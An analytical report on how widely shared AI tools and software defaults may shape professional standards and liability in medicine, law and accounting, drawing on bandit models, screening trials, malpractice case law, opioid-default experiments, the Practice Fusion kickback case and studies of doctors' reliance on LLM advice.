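They study it with a bandit problem, a standard computer science model named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player repeatedly chooses between machines with unknown odds and learns only about the machine she plays. A machine with a poor record may have been unlucky, but finding out costs money. A "greedy" player never spends money to find out and always picks the machine with the best record so far.

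Suppose drug A helps 50% of patients and drug B helps 60%, but nobody knows this yet. In an early test on ten patients each, A helps five and B, through bad luck, helps only four. (B would help four or fewer about 17% of the time.) The shared tool now recommends A by default, and doctors follow it. Unless A has a run of bad luck too, every later patient gets A. Its record grows to thousands of cases, while B's stays at four out of ten. Each doctor prescribes the drug with the better record, yet about ten fewer patients in every 100 get better than would have on B.

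Separate tools that learn from separate patients are less likely to all settle on the worse drug. If one tool has a probability p of settling permanently on A, the worse drug, then k independent tools all do so with probability p^k. If p is 70% after B's unlucky start, three tools would all settle on A about 34% of the time, and ten tools about 3% of the time. As long as one tool settles on B, its patients keep producing evidence, and anyone who combines the tools' records will eventually see that B is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely than polyculture to leave people unable to tell which option is best.

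They also give reasons why the danger may be smaller in practice. Most large online platforms experiment deliberately, and a few users who ignore the recommendations can produce enough evidence for everyone. Medicine has clinical trials, and some patients would get treatment B anyway because they could not tolerate treatment A. The risk is probably greatest for options that no company has a reason to test, such as a cheap old drug or a longer wait before the next scan.

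Hiring has a further safeguard, because only one firm can employ the top candidate and the others have to try people lower on the list. Even so, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, firms made better hires under polyculture than under ordinary monoculture, and the results revealed more about who the best candidates were. Firms made the best hires under pooled monoculture, which revealed about as much as polyculture. Medicine mostly lacks hiring's safeguard, since doctors can all prescribe drug A on the same day and none has to try B. The objection is therefore stronger in medicine than in hiring, for which Hedden and Raghavan developed it.

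### Variation that patients did not choose

The professional case for uniformity starts from how much medical care varies when nobody coordinates doctors. *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, a history of a project that maps medical care across the United States, describes an early study in Vermont. Researchers who expected to find areas with too little care instead found large differences between areas in surgery, hospital admissions and spending, which patients' needs did not seem to explain. Researchers call variation "unwarranted" when it reflects neither patients' needs, nor their informed wishes, nor evidence about what works.

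In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) tried to separate what doctors believe from what patients want. They asked cardiologists and primary care doctors how they would treat several hypothetical patients, and asked people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, what care they would want. They compared the answers with Medicare spending in 74 regions.

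One hypothetical patient was a 75-year-old with the most severe class of heart failure. Under the guidelines of the time, doctors should have discussed palliative care with him and not implanted a defibrillator. Only 29% of cardiologists said they would discuss palliative care always or most of the time. Across the sample, 24% of doctors were classed as "cowboys", who consistently recommended more intensive care than guidelines supported, and 37% as "comforters", who consistently favoured palliative care for the very ill.

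The shares of cowboys and comforters among a region's doctors, and how often those doctors wanted to see patients for routine visits, explained about 60% of the regional variation in end-of-life spending. Patients' preferences explained much less. Regions with more cowboys also spent more on heart attack patients, but those patients were no more likely to survive the year. Cutler and colleagues estimate that end-of-life spending would fall by 35%, and spending on heart attack patients by 12%, if there were no cowboys, all doctors were comforters and everyone followed the guidelines on routine visits. They call this estimate conjectural and acknowledge that their survey may have measured patients' preferences less accurately than doctors' beliefs.

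Studies of people who move between regions attribute more of the variation to patients. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams's *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* attributes 40–50% of the variation in Medicare patients' use of care to the patients themselves, including their health and preferences. Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues' *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization* (2024) finds that at least a third comes from how intensively doctors treat otherwise similar patients. Doctors' habits seem to account for a large part of the variation, though perhaps less than Cutler and colleagues' survey suggests.

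A good default could reduce departures from professional guidelines. For patients with stable chest pain, the guideline in Cutler and colleagues' survey recommended a visit every four to twelve months, but 21% of cardiologists wanted visits more often than every four months. A tool that proposed six months would bring those doctors back within the recommended range, and the vendor's default would spread a standard that a professional body had chosen.

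The same default would also affect doctors who already followed the guideline. A cardiologist who had good reason to see such patients every ten months might switch to every six.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The largest advance in screening came from a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

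Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned half the women to this standard procedure and half to screening with AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the trial used a single commercial product, Transpara, which gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas.

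With AI, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports a 44% drop in the radiologists' reading workload, which implies that most scans had only one human reader.

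Much as in the earlier example of two clinicians, the trial replaced many independent second opinions with a shared tool, and detection still improved. This is probably because the radiologists kept making their own judgments and the riskiest scans still had two readers. The result supports this division of work, but it does not show that doctors can safely follow a tool's answer without checking it.

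The benefit is also hard to judge from detection rates alone. Based on the trial's figures, AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Some may have been dangerous cancers that doctors caught early, while others might never have caused harm. Deciding how many harmless cancers are worth treating to catch one dangerous one requires a value judgment, which a vendor's risk threshold can influence.

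A shared tool can also lower detection in a different setting. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment with 758 scans, half of them showing cancer. AI support reduced the share of cancers that radiologists found from 81% to 75%, and increased the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared from 67% to 86%. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. The researchers had calibrated the software for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. A default that suits most patients may be wrong for a clinic that sees mainly high-risk ones.

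### From jobs to patients

The reply about a fixed number of jobs does not carry over to diagnosis, because recognising one patient's disease takes nothing from another.

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge the difference with the example of film awards. Every jury can choose the same best actor, so juries that shared a ranking would leave more actors without a prize. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit this, because nobody would watch a ceremony that merely repeated the last one. Clinics face less competitive pressure to differ, because patients rarely know which software their doctor uses, and a doctor who departs from her colleagues' practice may be taking a legal risk.

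The reply does hold where medicine has a fixed supply to distribute, such as donor organs or intensive care beds. A shared ranking changes who gets them but not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan say much the same about loans, because banks have a roughly fixed amount to lend. Most legal and accounting advice is closer to diagnosis. If every lawyer's tool overlooks a valid claim, every client with that claim loses out and no other client gains. The same is true when every accountant's software fails to suggest a tax deduction.

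Peng and Garg's argument for independent judgment does not fully apply to medicine either. In their job market, separate estimates give every applicant more chances of a lucky score, but the cutoff rises because the number of jobs is limited. When a patient sees several doctors, there is no such rise in the cutoff. If she accepts treatment as soon as one of them finds something, extra opinions will catch more disease but also produce more false alarms. Whether she is better off with independent doctors then depends on how harmful a missed disease would be compared with an unnecessary treatment.

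## The case that courts and professional duties will keep control

Shared defaults may improve or damage practice, but they bind nobody until someone with authority treats them as required. Many lawyers doubt that courts and professional bodies will treat a default as required merely because the tool is popular. In their view, the doctor, lawyer or accountant who signs the work remains answerable for it, whatever the software proposed. A judge may find it careless to follow a default even if everyone else does, and a professional who had a good reason to depart from it should be able to defend herself.

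Past cases partly support this view. American courts have long claimed the power to reject a practice even when a whole trade follows it. But they have rarely used that power against doctors, and they rely mostly on practitioners to tell them what good practice is. Those practitioners may be using the same AI tools.

### The tugs without working radios

The best-known case on custom and negligence arose from the loss of two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose had left Virginia with three barges each, and each tug lost one. The US government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, and three captains of other tugs testified that they had heard forecasts and taken shelter in time. The captains of the Hooper and the Montrose had brought their own radios, but neither worked properly.

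In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided against the tugs' owner on the basis of custom, citing testimony that 90% of coastal tugs had radios and concluding that their use was almost universal. Judge Learned Hand reached the same result for the Second Circuit in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), but he saw no general custom among owners, because many of the radios belonged to the captains and only one company supplied them to its tugs. He added that a custom of doing without radios would not have mattered. A whole calling, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and "Courts must in the end say what is required".

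In Hand's own account of the case, some tugs had radios and some did not, so he only had to side with the more careful owners. Lawyers often cite it more broadly, as a case in which a court condemned the custom of an entire industry.

His broader principle has nevertheless lasted. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported decisions on harm involving technologies from railways to digital platforms, and found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case and that breaching one is rarely enough to lose it. Judges treat standards as evidence of what was reasonable, and they often argue more about whether a jury should hear that evidence than about what the standard requires. The sample is fairly small and mostly covers fields where courts defer less to custom than in medicine.

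On this reasoning, a court could find every clinic in a state negligent if they all used software that left out an inexpensive and essential check. But the tug owner lost because it had failed to provide a new device, so the same precedent would also help a patient who argues that her doctor should have used AI.

Courts can speed up the adoption of a technology without ordering it, as they did with X-rays. Hurwitz and Lu recount that doctors were cautious about X-rays after Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated them in 1895, but judges soon accepted the pictures as evidence in malpractice trials. Surgeons were then advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, even if chiefly for their own protection, and the practice became standard partly because it was useful in court.

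### Why doctors could rely on custom

Doctors have traditionally faced a more lenient test than tug owners. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) reports that New Jersey's model instructions have for decades told jurors to compare a doctor with the average physician in the same field, and to take the standard from expert witnesses rather than guess at it. A doctor who followed her colleagues' customary practice would normally win.

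In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) explains that courts replace reasonable care with customary care in medicine and law because people need these services, the possible harm is severe, and nobody can write one rule that fits every case. Crootof adds in a Jotwell review of the article that things can go terribly wrong for a patient or client even when the professional does everything right, which gives judges a reason to distrust jurors' instincts. Relying on custom protects competent doctors from being judged in hindsight. It also makes it easier for a widely used default to become part of the standard of care than in most other trades.

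The most famous exception is *Helling v. Carey*, decided by the Supreme Court of Washington in 1974. Barbara Helling had consulted two eye specialists for years about her contact lenses before they first measured her eye pressure, when she was 32. She had glaucoma and had already lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The jury sided with the doctors, but the Washington court held them negligent, noting that the test was simple, harmless and inexpensive, and that giving it required no judgment.

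A formula that Hand proposed in a later case helps to explain the result. A precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose the test costs $10 and always detects the disease, and treatment then saves the patient's sight. Finding one case means testing about 25,000 people, which costs $250,000. If preventing one person's blindness is worth more than that, doctors should give the test even though nearly every result will be normal. The calculation leaves out false alarms and the need to repeat the test every few years.

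The formula is much less helpful for the small lung nodule. Whether a second scan at six months is better than one at ten depends partly on how much the patient minds months of worry, and a judge has no obvious way to work that out. Courts are therefore much better placed to overrule a default that leaves out something cheap and clearly useful than one that depends on a value judgment.

Few courts have followed *Helling*, and Healthcare Perspectives Blog found no reported New Jersey decision that cites it. Washington's highest court did keep the rule in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), even though the state had passed a statute on the standard of care after *Helling*. But three of the judges in *Helling* were uneasy about calling doctors negligent when they had taken all the usual precautions, and preferred to hold them liable without fault.

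### The new restatement

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, law professors and practising lawyers, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Restatements summarise judge-made law and sometimes nudge it in a new direction. Courts don't have to follow them, but judges often cite them.

The new text moves away from custom, though not as far as Helling did. Section 5 defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, an update to a health law casebook, describes this standard as informed by customary practice but not determined by it. In the lung nodule case, an expert could say that most doctors scan at six months but that ten months is also competent. The opinion that ten months is competent would matter less under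 a pure custom test.

Section 6 could help the doctor more directly. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, a doctor who complied with a guideline from an authoritative body has enough evidence for a jury to find in her favour, although the jury does not have to. A patient cannot use the same guideline to prove that the doctor fell short. The doctor who scanned at eleven months could therefore point to the Fleischner Society's range of six to twelve months. A vendor's default has no such status unless an authoritative body adopts it.

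The new restatement's practical effect is uncertain. No reported opinion had examined it by March 2025. By one law professor's count, about 40% of states already used the language of reasonable care, so the change may be small for them. Aaron, Robertson and King expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now (*A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, 2025).

### When the expert uses the tool too

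Even under the restatement, a patient usually has to prove a breach through a qualified expert. This requirement is the weakest point in the case for judicial control, because an expert can in good faith describe an AI tool's defaults as the profession's standard.

In the lung nodule case, the patient's expert bases her testimony about six-month scans on her own practice, the records she sees at her hospital and what younger colleagues do. If she and the other doctors all use the same tool, all of this evidence reflects its six-month default. The jurors hear that the profession scans at six months, but not that the number came from a vendor.

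A well-prepared defence lawyer would try to separate the two by asking the expert why six months is better than ten, and whether she would have chosen it without the software. But the lawyer must first suspect the tool, and the expert may not know how it influenced her. She may also have little experience of later scans and sincerely believe ten months is too long. The restatement's wording would not solve this, because it relies on what doctors regard as competent, which the tool may also have changed.

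Courts also protect doctors who differ from the majority. Many American courts accept the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession. English law has a similar rule, which Berz traces to the 1957 case Bolam. Under it, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor who prefers ten months is therefore fairly safe as long as enough colleagues agree with her. But if everyone follows the default for long enough, she may have no minority left to cite.

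Hall, one of the three reporters who drafted the restatement, observes in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that judges also often accept the way doctors and nurses divide tasks among themselves. Some courts, for example, will not blame a surgeon for a nurse's error in counting sponges. Hall is writing about teams of people, but if hospitals came to treat some checks as the software's job, the same deference could make it harder to blame a doctor who did not repeat them.

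### Must a doctor follow the better machine?

Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require the use of machines that are demonstrably better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. Berz, writing about English law in 2026, differs mainly on what would create that duty, arguing that better average performance is not enough.

One of Berz's reasons is that a tool that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in the case, who might be a leading specialist. It may also do worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups underrepresented in its training data. A court has to decide whether this doctor treated this patient reasonably, which it can't fully determine from the tool's overall record.

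An example that Berz uses to show how doctors misread test results also illustrates how little an accurate tool may establish about one patient. A screening test detects 90% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Suppose 10,000 women take it, of whom 1%, or 100, have cancer. The test flags 90 of these 100, but also 891 of the 9,900 healthy women. The chance that a flagged woman has cancer is

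90 / (90 + 891) ≈ 9%

About ten out of eleven flags are false alarms, so a doctor should usually order further tests rather than treat a flag as a diagnosis. But a court that knew only the detection rate might wrongly conclude that she had ignored a near-certain cancer.

Berz argues that doctors can have a duty to use an AI tool only if regulators have approved it, an institution such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its scope, data and limits. A duty to follow a particular answer also requires that the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the tool gave it. Once these conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the tool has to give a good reason, such as that the patient falls outside the group the developer designed it for. General unease would not be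 enough.

This would leave the decision with NICE, a public body that can publish its reasons. But a tool's diagnoses come in the same product as its other defaults, so NICE would have to say which outputs it had assessed.

Berz also concedes that custom may later replace formal endorsement. Once doctors generally accept a model as reliable for some purpose, following it may count as evidence of responsible practice, and doctors who depart from it will have to justify doing so. The endorsement condition therefore protects doctors less once a tool becomes ordinary.

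Berz also limits the argument to systems that find patterns in medical data and expressly leaves out generative models, including the chatbots that many doctors now consult. An institution would find a chatbot much harder to endorse in advance, because it answers thousands of kinds of question and changes with each update.

David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, puts more weight on how many doctors use a tool. He told Physicians Practice (*Tech at warp speed*, 2026) that failing to use AI won't be a breach while too few doctors use it, but that this could change once it is pervasive in a subspecialty. He expects the shift to be gradual and uneven. If he is right, a popular tool could change the standard before any institution has examined the tool.

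### Liability for following or ignoring AI

No reported decision appears to have settled how AI use changes the standard of care. Predictions therefore rest on older malpractice rules, under which a doctor's safest course is usually to give standard treatment, whatever the software recommends.

Today's liability rules encourage doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual drug for a patient with migraines. If the doctor prescribes the usual drug and it fails, she can generally defend herself by pointing to standard practice. If she prescribes the unusual drug and it harms the patient, she will probably struggle to defend herself, because the AI's recommendation alone does not make the treatment acceptable. These rules limit a vendor's power to introduce new treatments, but they do little about defaults that select among accepted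 ones, since the doctor is within standard practice either way.

Jurors may be more willing to excuse a doctor who followed an AI's advice. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this with 2,000 people, who stood in for jurors and judged written scenarios in which a patient was harmed. The scenarios varied whether the AI recommended standard or non-standard care and whether the doctor followed its advice. Participants typically thought a doctor should not be liable for following a recommendation of non-standard care. They were more divided about a doctor who rejected such a recommendation and gave standard care. On the whole, they found both choices fairly reasonable.

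The experiment gives defaults some indirect support, because it suggests that AI advice can make an unusual decision look reasonable to ordinary people. It does not establish how real malpractice cases would end, because jurors hear competing experts, judges can decide some issues without a jury, and most cases settle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Physicians Practice that following AI advice "already seems to reduce the risk of liability". Jurors may be more sympathetic to physicians who follow AI advice, but no verdicts yet confirm that doing so reduces liability.

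For now, most of the legal risk falls on doctors and hospitals. Gerke points to the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a medical device maker can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who must then interpret the information for the patient. An executive at The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told the same magazine that malpractice law does not clearly divide responsibility between the doctor, the health system and the technology company. The executive added that doctors bear the primary risk because they sign the record.

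This supports the claim that professionals stay answerable, but they can be answerable without having control. A doctor who may have to pay for a mistake has a strong reason to check the software's answer. She still cannot see how the vendor trained the software, and she usually cannot change the default for anyone but herself. Physicians Practice cites a 2024 paper that warns of clinicians becoming "liability sinks", who carry the blame for systems they had little part in designing.

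Records could help courts spot a tool's influence. Berz argues that English judges may draw conclusions against a hospital that failed in a duty to keep records of an AI system's output. In the lung nodule case, a log could show that the software had proposed six months for every low-risk patient, which would help a court tell a default from a medical judgment. The court would need other patients' records too, since one record would show only one recommendation.

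### What lawyers owe their clients

Lawyers have the most explicit guidance on AI. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies its existing conduct rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, while the states' own rules are binding. A breach of those rules can be evidence in a malpractice case, but it does not automatically make a lawyer liable to a client.

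The opinion covers several duties:

- Competence. A lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and cannot do. How much she must check depends on the tool and the task.
- Confidentiality. She needs the client's informed consent before she enters confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough.
- Communication. She may have to tell the client about the tool, for example if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.
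- Honesty in court. She must check citations and correct false statements to the judge.
- Supervision. Managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure that staff are trained. The 43% of firms without an AI policy in the 8am survey would have trouble showing that they had done this.
- Fees. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for time she actually spent, even if the work would once have taken much longer.

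In February 2025 the Texas ethics committee reached broadly similar conclusions in its Opinion 705.

These duties work well against plain errors. If a brief cites a case that does not exist, the lawyer has broken a rule and the judge can punish her, and the vendor's terms of service do not excuse her. Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, apologized to a bankruptcy court for errors of this kind.

They work less well against defaults that are lawful but debatable. Suppose a drafting tool always proposes a lease clause that favours landlords. A tenant's lawyer who checks it will find the clause is valid and the citations are real. Whether she notices that a better clause was available depends on her knowledge of leases. The opinion forbids lawyers to leave tasks that call for professional judgment entirely to AI, but it gives no guidance on how to recognise a judgment already built into the tool's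 draft.

The opinion also allows less checking when a tool is designed for legal work and the lawyer's experience gives her good reason to trust it. This is sensible for accuracy, but a clause that has never caused a problem will get less scrutiny over time. The opinion also suggests that lawyers may one day need generative AI to do some tasks competently. The bar association would then have helped make using such tools a duty without having approved any tool's defaults.

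### Why custom has less room in accounting

Accountants can rely less on what their colleagues do because more of their duties are in writing. Davis writes in *Professional Liability Risks for CPA Firms in 2026*, a law firm's white paper, that professional standards often define the standard of care for accountants. Plaintiffs, regulators and peer reviewers start by asking which standards applied and whether the firm complied with them and documented its compliance.

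A widespread default is a poor defence when it conflicts with the profession's own written standard. Under AU-C 240, the auditing standard on fraud for private companies, an auditor must consider the risk that fraud has distorted the accounts and respond to any risks she finds. If every firm's software skipped this step, every firm would be in breach of the standard, and a court would not need to reason, as Hand did, that a whole calling had fallen behind.

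The standards leave more to the auditor's judgment once she starts work. She has to decide how serious a risk is, how many transactions to test and whether to believe a manager's explanation for an odd payment. Suppose her software rates a client's sales as low risk and proposes checking 25 invoices. If the client turns out to have invented sales, lawyers for both sides will call other accountants to testify about what a competent auditor would have done. Accounting then has the same weakness as medicine, because some of those accountants may use the same software.

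Auditors do have to keep better records of their decisions. Davis advises that the file should show which risks the team identified, what it did about them and why it accepted one explanation over another. An auditor who kept the 25 invoices the software proposed should therefore be able to give a reason beyond the software's suggestion. The profession's quality management standard, SQMS No. 1, also requires each firm to identify risks to the quality of its work, respond to them and evaluate its quality management system every year. A firm could treat an unexamined default as one of those risks.

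For AI, Davis recommends a written policy, human review of the output and a rule that staff tell their supervisor when they use it. In a lawsuit, these controls help show that AI was a tool and did not replace professional judgment. They are less convincing if staff approve the output as a matter of routine. Software that proposes a sample of 25 invoices can also draft the paragraph explaining why 25 is enough, and a reviewer who sees only the file may not be able to tell whether the auditor considered the number.

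## How far defaults change what professionals do

A default can become custom only if professionals keep it, or at least move towards it. The clearest evidence on how often they do comes from electronic health records, the software doctors use to write notes and order drugs. Many of these programs fill in the number of tablets on a new prescription. Researchers can change only that number and see what doctors prescribe.

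### Pre-filled opioid prescriptions

Juan Carlos Montoy, an emergency physician, and his colleagues published an experiment of this kind in 2020. They ran it in two California emergency departments, where the software normally filled in 12 opioid tablets at one and 20 at the other. As NEJM Clinician explains, for 20 weeks they reset the number every four weeks, choosing at random among 5, 10, 15 and a blank field. Prescribers could always type a different number. According to Physician's Weekly, 104 of them wrote 4,320 opioid prescriptions, and each tablet added to the default raised the average prescription by 0.19 tablets. Raising the default by ten tablets would therefore add about two:

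10 × 0.19 = 1.9 tablets

If every prescriber had accepted the default, the increase would have been ten. The actual increase was about a fifth of that. We can't tell from the average whether a fifth of prescriptions followed the default completely or most of them shifted a little.

The effect was also uneven. HCPLive's *Altering EHR settings reduces amount prescribed opioids* reports that doctors prescribed 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of either 10 or 15. But in one comparison, prescriptions were larger with a default of 10 than with 12. Only one department ever had the 12-tablet default, in the weeks before and after the experiment, so its usual habits may explain this exception. Wang, in *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing*, adds that two departments are a small sample and that the researchers did not know why each patient received opioids.

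*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger trial at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx. Half the sites got a default of 10 tablets, and the rest kept their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank field. Over two years, 490 prescribers wrote new opioid prescriptions for 21,331 patients. The share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at sites with the new default, but it also rose from 28.4% to 36.0% at sites that kept their settings, so something else was also changing prescribing. After adjusting for differences between the sites, the researchers attribute 7.6 percentage points of the rise to the default.

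The study also estimates that the default cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. This figure is less certain because the unadjusted average fell at least as much at the sites that kept their old settings.

Patients at the two groups of sites were about equally likely to get another opioid prescription within 30 days, and to visit a clinic, an emergency department or a hospital. The total strength of the opioids they received over those 30 days did not differ significantly. Bachhuber and colleagues suggest that the trial may have been too small to detect a difference, or that later prescriptions made up for the smaller first ones. But an exploratory analysis found signs of harm among patients on the most tightly controlled opioids, such as oxycodone. With the lower default, these patients were more likely to need a second prescription and to go to an emergency department, perhaps because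 ten tablets had not controlled their pain.

Other studies mostly found effects in the same direction, but their size varied by place. Bachhuber and colleagues list ten earlier studies in which a new or lower default, sometimes combined with other measures, was associated with smaller prescriptions. Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, found that a redesigned default brought prescribing closer to guidelines at one healthcare organisation and had no significant effect at another.

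### An alert that a drug company paid for

Hospitals lowered their opioid defaults to protect patients, but a vendor can use the same kind of setting to serve someone who pays for it. Practice Fusion gave doctors free medical record software and earned part of its income from drug companies. In 2016 it contracted with an opioid manufacturer to build an alert about pain for just under $960,000. These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true. The document calls the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X", which Brouwer identifies as Purdue Pharma in *Criminal Conspiracy Alleged By Vermont Prosecutors Involved Purdue Pharma*.

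The alert had three parts. The first prompted doctors to record a pain score. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with repeated high scores or chronic pain. The third told doctors to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine entries, from "adjuvant pharmacotherapy" to "surgical procedure". One entry was opioid therapy, including extended-release opioids, which the manufacturer's marketing staff had asked to have included. These drugs are highly addictive, and doctors should reserve them for severe, continuous pain.

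The menu listed nine options in alphabetical order, with no field pre-filled. The national guideline of the time ranked these options. It recommended treatment without opioids where possible, and short-acting opioids first for patients who did start them. Staff at both companies had read the guideline while designing the alert, but they left its recommendations out. The menu influenced doctors by presenting a drug of last resort as an ordinary choice.

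The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Practice Fusion had forecast that it would bring the manufacturer 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. In December 2016, more than two years before the alert ended, the company's own data suggested that extended-release opioids were the least effective of the treatments it compared, with only 39% of patients reporting less pain.

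Practice Fusion admitted that the alert led to additional prescriptions, but nobody knows how many. The court document records only that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. Doctors who treat a lot of pain would have seen more alerts, so the alert may not explain all of the difference.

Practice Fusion paid $145 million in total (U.S. Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*). More than $26 million was for the criminal case, and the rest settled civil claims, including allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts and false certification of the software. In 2022 the company paid another $200,000 to resolve allegations, which it denied, that it had neglected the outside oversight it had agreed to (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc.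 Resolve Allegations of Violations*).

Prosecutors had a case because Practice Fusion took payment for the menu. If the company had built the same menu through carelessness, the law against kickbacks would not have applied, even though doctors would have seen the same nine options. Selling influence over clinical decisions also differs from selling labelled advertising. In an internal email from 2014, someone at the company warned that selling such influence "has legal implications", and contrasted it with displaying a banner.

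### Standard audit programs

Accounting has an older example of defaults shared by many firms, and here nobody was paying to influence the result. Smaller firms buy audit programs that list the steps for checking each part of a client's accounts. Professional standards require the auditor to first work out where that client's accounts are most likely to be wrong, then choose steps that address those risks.

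Journal of Accountancy's *Taking the risk out of risk assessment* (2018) reports that in 2016 the AICPA's peer review program found more than one in ten firms in breach of the standards on assessing or responding to risks. Reviewers repeatedly saw auditors assess the risks because the rules required it, then ignore the assessment and complete the standard audit program. Some did too much work on safe parts of the accounts, and others never tested the parts most likely to be wrong.

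In the article's example, two manufacturers have records that may overstate their stock. At the first, the worry is theft, so the auditor should count expensive items that are easy to resell. At the second, staff have made mistakes when goods arrive, so a random sample and more time watching deliveries would be better. An auditor who draws a random sample at both could spend hours at the first counting goods that nobody would steal.

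Dan Hevia, writing as chair of the AICPA's Peer Review Board in Accounting Today's *Significant and Pervasive Audit Deficiencies within Accounting Firms*, says some auditors rate every risk as moderate, which hides the problem by making the basic program look like a suitable response. Others find the bought programs excessive for small clients and use only parts of them, which can leave out important steps. Neither article gives the number of failures that involved bought materials, so the one-in-ten figure does not measure the harm those materials did.

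Publishers meant their audit programs as a starting point, and the profession has its own formal checks on such materials. Yet a completed checklist makes an audit look finished, and firms that had never dealt with each other all failed to fit the work to the client. This habit did not become the standard. Peer reviewers marked firms down for it because a written rule required auditors to tailor their work. Reviewers would have had much less to object to if the rule had left that choice open.

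### Right and wrong advice from language models

A language model usually proposes an answer about a particular case and explains it, rather than giving a professional just a number or a list of steps. Researchers test how much doctors rely on such answers by showing them a mixture of right and wrong ones.

In a trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Around 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with advice that included errors, a gap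 of 14 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often doctors changed their minds after seeing a model's answer. They had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the model's answer with the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who were wrong switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right. They did not accept every answer they saw, and kept their own correct answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong, but that means they gave up about one in three of those correct answers.

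When doctors judged that none of the cited passages supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one passage did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Vendors often present citations as a safeguard, and in this study citations did help doctors accept good advice, but a passage on the right disease could also make a wrong answer look proven. These figures rest on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the overall gain may have come from thinking twice.

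Warnings can help doctors who use AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT that contained errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice. The method depends on the other models detecting the first model's errors.

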